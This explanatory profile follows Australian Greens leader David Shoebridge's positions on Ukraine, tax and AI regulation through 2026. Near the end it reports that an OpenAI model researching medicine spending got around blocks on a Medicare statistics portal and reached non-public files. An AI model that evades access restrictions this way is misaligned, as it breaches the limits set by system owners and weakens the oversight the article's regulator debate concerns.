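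The objections from fellow Greens were harder to dismiss as partisan. On 17 October the Party of Greens of Ukraine declared that "dogmatic pacifism kills", in a statement reproduced in Ukraine Solidarity Campaign's *Only victory over the aggressor can restore lasting peace* (2026). The party compared his condition to asking a criminal for permission to call the police, since Russia can veto any Security Council resolution. It also argued that the environment could not be protected while Russian forces destroyed dams, mined farmland and burned nature reserves. It thanked the Australian Greens for their other support and praised Hanson-Young, his recent rival, for her public stand on Ukraine.

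Shoebridge replied that the policy had not changed since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. At the National Press Club he said the Greens were committed to "peace and non-violence" but still supported the people of Ukraine. His answer is consistent with his party's opposition to the arms trade, but it does not address the veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a country defend itself, and others help it, without the Council's prior approval. His condition is therefore a political choice, and in this war it amounts to a refusal. He could defend that refusal on pacifist grounds, but he would have to explain how Ukraine could stop an invading army without weapons.

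### The National Press Club speech

Shoebridge set out his economic program at the National Press Club in Canberra on 28 October 2026. He was also dealing with allegations that Greens senator Jordon Steele-John had behaved inappropriately towards women. Steele-John denied any wrongdoing and was on leave while the party's Western Australian branch investigated.

The central proposal was to raise the tax-free income threshold from $18,200 to $26,000. The lowest tax rate is due to be 14 cents in the dollar from July 2027, so freeing another $7,800 from tax would save a worker up to $1,092 a year, or $21 a week. People on income support would receive an extra $1,000 a year. The Queenslander's *Money for nothing* (2026) put the cost at $22 billion a year, which the Greens would cover with a 25 per cent tax on gas exports and a resource rent tax that rises with market prices.

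Most of the money would come from the gas tax, which Shoebridge said would raise $17 billion a year (The Point, *Because of course we should*, 2026). He argued that Australians pay more tax on beer than gas companies pay on their export profits. This is true of the Petroleum Resource Rent Tax, a special tax on oil and gas profits, but gas companies also pay company tax and, on some projects, royalties. The Point cited polling that found support for the gas tax among voters of all parties, including One Nation. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for the tax, so its coverage is not neutral.

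Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. Writing for The Point (2026), Maiy Azize agreed with Shoebridge about housing and privatisation but found it baffling that his answer was a tax cut. She argued that this treats tax as a burden rather than a way to pay for services everyone uses, and that the Greens should not present tax cuts as redistribution. She also thought the party had almost certainly begun work on the policy before he became leader.

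Azize is right about the tax cut taken alone. A surgeon would save as much as a full-time cleaner, and someone who earns too little to pay income tax would save nothing. The whole package is more progressive because it moves money from resource companies to households. But the $1,000 for people on income support is only $19 a week, and the Australian Greens themselves say JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment, is 50 per cent below the poverty line. The same $22 billion could do far more for the poorest people if less of it went to people on good incomes.

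Shoebridge said the plan would not add to inflation because new corporate taxes would offset it. This is only partly convincing, because households would probably spend much of the money in Australia, while many of the companies paying the tax would otherwise have sent part of it to shareholders overseas. Total spending in Australia could therefore rise even if the budget balanced. The revenue is also less certain than the cost. Gas prices swing widely, and the Greens want Australia to move away from gas, which would shrink the revenue funding a permanent tax cut.

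The Greens had little immediate prospect of passing the tax. In June they had called for a national vote on it after the government chose a gas reservation policy instead (Australian Greens, *Labor must listen to the people, not the gas lobby*, 2026). Reservation makes exporters keep some gas for Australian customers, which may lower local prices but raises no revenue. Labor did not need the Greens' votes for that policy because of its November deal with the Liberals. The Greens called the deal a "slap in the face" to people who wanted the tax.

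Shoebridge was soon campaigning again in his home state, New South Wales. In early December he visited the Northern Rivers, in the state's far north, where he supported the Greens candidate Mandy Nolan and proposed a publicly owned "people's bank" for the state (Lowe, 2026, *Q&A with Greens leader David Shoebridge*).

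## How did AI become part of his brief, and what laws does he want?

Shoebridge came to technology policy late in his state career, through two inquiries. NSW Parliament lists him as a member of a select committee on technological change and the future of work from March 2020 to March 2022, which studied gig work, automation and the surveillance of employees. From August 2020 to March 2021 he was also a substitute member of the committee examining the state government's cybersecurity. Earlier in 2020, attackers had broken into the email accounts of 47 staff at Service NSW, the agency that handles driver's licences and many other everyday government services. He chaired neither inquiry, and both were small parts of a workload that included the grants scandal.

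In June 2022 he took on the Greens' digital rights portfolio, which then covered privacy, data and online regulation. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and AI soon became a large part of the job.

In March 2024 the Greens helped Labor pass a digital ID bill through the Senate. It expanded a voluntary system that lets people prove who they are online without sending copies of a passport or licence to each business. But that November they voted against a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which passed the Senate by 34 votes to 19. Shoebridge argued that the ban would most harm vulnerable young people, especially LGBTQI teenagers and those in regional areas, by cutting them off from support. The Greens preferred a legal duty on platforms to make their products safer for everyone, but that approach would leave children on the platforms while regulators and companies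 argue over what the duty requires.

### The 2024 Senate inquiry

Senator James McGrath, a Queensland conservative, complained in an undated media release that Labor and the Greens had voted down his motion for a joint committee on AI, and accused both parties of sticking "their head in a bucket of sand". The release does not give the Greens' reason. If the Greens had doubts about holding an inquiry, they had dropped them by 26 March 2024, when the Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired it, Shoebridge was deputy chair, and McGrath was a member.

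The committee was due to report in September, but the Senate gave it until 26 November to consider how generative AI had affected the American election. The committee concluded that the effect had been slight. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that its main recommendation was a new law to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The government had already published a paper with three options: amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or pass a single AI Act. The committee chose the AI Act and wanted it to define "high-risk" by general principles, backed by a list of examples that would include general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT.

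Shoebridge attached additional comments to the report rather than dissenting. In them, the Australian Greens called it "a little disappointing" that the report proposed no overarching strategy. He also thought the focus on high-risk AI had left more ordinary uses without enough scrutiny. His first recommendation was therefore to consult on a national strategy that would build Australia's own AI capacity, prepare workers for change and set environmental goals.

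He also raised a problem with contracts in the creative industries. Witnesses had told the committee that companies were interpreting old agreements, some signed before generative AI existed, as permission to train models on an artist's work or copy a performer's voice. Shoebridge asked for regulatory guidance to stop this. The problem is easy to miss in debates about copyright, because copyright law does little for a voice actor who has already signed away the rights to the recordings. Guidance may not be enough, though, because a court would probably enforce a contract worded broadly enough to cover AI training unless parliament changed the law.

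Shoebridge proposed that government software should make decisions without human intervention only where the person affected would be better off. A computer could approve a pension by itself, for example, but an official would have to decide to refuse one or to raise a debt. He tied the rule to public mistrust after Robodebt. It would have required an official to approve each Robodebt debt, but that might not have been enough, because officials instructed to rely on income averaging could still have approved unlawful debts. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to decisions that help one person at another's expense, such as child support assessments.

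His last recommendation was a plan for the environmental effects of AI. He wanted new building standards for data centres, incentives to use renewable energy, benchmarks for power and water use, and public reporting on each centre's lifetime impact.

The Coalition members' dissent was qualified. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Linda Reynolds said they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act but would accept one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They thought such an Act would "invariably" hurt productivity. They opposed treating every use of AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, and disagreed with a submission that had called keystroke and email monitoring "dehumanising". They also attacked the government for doing nothing, quoting its industry department's January 2024 statement that "existing laws do not adequately prevent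 AI-facilitated harms before they occur". That statement counts against their position as well as the government's, because most existing laws let a regulator or a victim respond after something has gone wrong, while a dedicated Act could require companies to test a system before anyone relies on it.

### The digital rights regulator

At the 2025 federal election the Greens proposed an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights. It would have required Digital Rights Impact Assessments for machine learning and other AI technologies "that can negatively impact the public". It would also have made large technology companies more open about their algorithms and generative AI, widened access to their data, and established who is responsible when AI causes harm. The independent Parliamentary Budget Office outlined these details in its costing of the proposal, *Independent Regulator of Digital Rights*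 (2025).

The Greens modelled the regulator on eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, with 140 full-time staff and $50 million a year. It would have started work in July 2026 and grown over three years, costing $25.1 million in 2026–27, $40.0 million in 2027–28 and $50.0 million in 2028–29, a total of $115.1 million before interest on the extra government debt. The costing left out income from fines because nobody could estimate how often companies would break the rules.

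The Parliamentary Budget Office did not assess whether the money would be enough, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The budget would not have risen with inflation, so wages would have taken a growing share of it. On the office's figures, annual staffing and establishment costs would have risen from $27.5 million to $30.1 million by 2035–36, and the money left for the regulator's suppliers and equipment would have fallen from $18.0 million to $15.4 million. The office also warned that the cost was "highly sensitive" to how fast AI spread, which it had not estimated.

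The scope was also very wide, because almost any AI system can harm someone, including software that sorts job applications, sets insurance premiums or schedules hospital beds. If the regulator had to check an assessment of each system properly, 140 people could not keep up. If companies assessed themselves and the regulator checked a sample, 140 might be enough, but the assessments could become a formality. It is unclear from the published summary which approach the Greens intended, or whether the regulator could have kept a dangerous system off the market.

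### The case against a new law

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued against Shoebridge's approach. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that heavy regulation would put some of that gain at risk. It wanted the government to review existing laws first, fix any gaps, where possible with rules that apply to all technologies, and pause work on mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete. It also opposed a "right to erasure", which would let people make companies delete their personal information, because it thought compliance would be expensive and the benefit to privacy uncertain.

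In the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), Shoebridge compared the Productivity Commission's report to a "corporate wish list of Amazon, Google and Apple" and accused the Commission of using "overly optimistic financial projections" to avoid proper rules. He called for a stand-alone AI Act, with an AI Safety Commission to manage emerging risks.

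Some of this was unfair. The Commission's projection was much smaller than the $115 billion a year that McGrath and Reynolds had quoted in their dissent. Shoebridge also said that Europe, Canada and the UK were building proper AI laws while Australia became a "wild west". The European Union had passed an AI Act, but Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 and Britain had not introduced one. He had a stronger case on the right to erasure, since Europeans had had one for years and companies operating there had learned to comply. The Commission's plan to review first and legislate later also depends on quick reviews, because AI products change every few months.

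The government largely followed the Commission's approach. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws, and the proposed mandatory guardrails "went nowhere", according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In April 2026, sixteen months after the Senate inquiry reported, the government formally replied that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). It had funded an AI Safety Institute with $29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers, but said the institute "will not be a regulator". In response to Shoebridge's recommendations on a national strategy and the environment, it pointed to the AI plan and promised voluntary principles for data centres.

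### The July plan and the call for an AI Act

The government's position changed within months. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese (2026) promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to reach parliament early in 2027. The most detailed commitments concerned data centres. Large new ones would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they took out. The prime minister also promised that companies could not train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist had control, including over the price. An Office of AI in his department would coordinate the work.

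The energy rules delivered much of what Shoebridge had asked for in 2024, but he gave the government no credit for them. His comments in the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026) were about who would enforce the standards. He said a serious government would create an independent regulator with strong legal powers instead of opening "another door inside the PMs office" to lobbyists. UTS had made this point more mildly, describing the new office as either a coordinated approach or, "more cynically", a single door for lobbyists. Shoebridge also objected to giving American AI companies access to government data, and to the continued role of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, in Defence and other agencies.

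His concern about independence is reasonable. An office inside the prime minister's department answers to Albanese, who said in the same speech that the government was serious about attracting investment from AI companies. But Shoebridge went too far in saying that the government "still hasn't legislated a single enforceable protection". In August 2024 it had amended the criminal law to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made or altered with AI.

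In the same release, Sarah Hanson-Young called for a moratorium on approving and building the largest data centres until laws on energy, water and community impact were in place. She was the party's spokesperson for communications, arts and environment and chaired a Senate inquiry into AI data centres, and she said that more than 90 were already in the pipeline. Shoebridge had covered data centres in his 2024 recommendations, but by 2026 they were mainly Hanson-Young's subject, while he covered the regulation of AI itself.

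The Australian Greens made AI an official part of Shoebridge's brief on 7 September, when they named him spokesperson for digital rights and AI. In the announcement, the party called for an AI Act, a minister for AI, and "ethical, Australian owned and controlled, AI". Shoebridge said the government's response had been slow and incoherent because responsibility for AI was scattered across the government and a jumble of laws. Albanese had partly conceded this in July, when he described the approach until then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". A dedicated minister could make one person clearly responsible for the policy. But AI affects hospitals, schools, workplaces and the armed forces, so other ministers would keep most of the relevant powers, and the AI minister would still have to persuade them.

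He has described the AI Act only in outline. Between August 2025 and September 2026 he asked for mandatory guardrails, legal protections for children, workers and creators, and an independent body to enforce them. His statements do not specify which uses of AI the Act would ban, what companies would have to do before releasing a product, or how large the penalties would be. He has called the enforcer first a digital rights regulator, then an AI Safety Commission and later an "independent AI regulator". These may be the same body, but a body that protects privacy would need quite different staff from one that tests advanced models.

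Australian-owned AI is the least developed of his proposals. Shoebridge argues that Australians supply the land, energy and water for AI while foreign companies keep the profits and the control. In his announcement, he does not say whether the country should train an advanced model or run existing ones on computers it controls. Training a model that could compete with the leading American ones would be extremely expensive. Running a freely downloadable model on Australian machines would cost far less and keep sensitive data in the country, but the technology would still come from abroad.

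His support for Australian-owned AI may also conflict with the strong protection he wants for creators. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, has identified copyright licensing as the first barrier to training AI models in Australia, and an Australian-owned developer would face it too. Protecting creators is a defensible choice, but it would make Australian AI more expensive.

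### The "toothless" regulator

In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its models had broken into part of a government website three months earlier, on 18 June. The model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the model obtained no personal details and that the data has since become public. OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

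On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. It would enforce six duties on frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, set them out, these companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
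- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change with the technology

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke these rules, including by refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) noted that the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, but that Albanese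 had committed to it.

Shoebridge, by then party leader, responded the same day with a release headlined "Albanese spin can't conceal total capitulation to vampire AI corporations". In it, the Australian Greens called the regulator "toothless" and blamed a "PMO managed and Labor controlled committee process", referring to the prime minister's office. The complaint about process has some merit, because the government announced the regulator before parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI had finished its inquiry. The committee's final report later that month contained more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

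"Toothless" is harder to defend. At least on paper, the body can punish companies for hiding an incident or refusing a test, and it is much closer to what Shoebridge had demanded in July than the coordinating office he criticised then had been. How strong its powers are will depend on the legislation. The government had not set the size of the penalties or a date for introducing the bill, and a fine that would ruin a small company might mean little to OpenAI.

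The narrow scope of the six duties is a better reason for Shoebridge to be dissatisfied. They apply to the developers of the most advanced models and deal mainly with safety and security. They would not cover an employer that uses ordinary software to watch its staff, or a department that runs another Robodebt, which needed no advanced AI. His 2025 regulator would have covered any AI that could harm the public, and his 2024 rule on automated decisions would have applied regardless of the software used. A government could adopt both approaches, since they address different dangers.

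The government's plan is more specific than his on one of those dangers. His 2024 comments, the 2025 regulator proposal and his statements of July and September 2026 do not mention autonomous weapons or the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. They concentrate on privacy, work, creators, children, the environment and the power of American companies. An AI Safety Commission might have dealt with loss of control among the "emerging risks" he wanted it to manage, but he did not say so. The omission matters more after the Medicare incident, in which a model evaded the restrictions on a website without anyone telling it to. The omission of weapons is also surprising, because Shoebridge has been his party's defence spokesperson since 2022.
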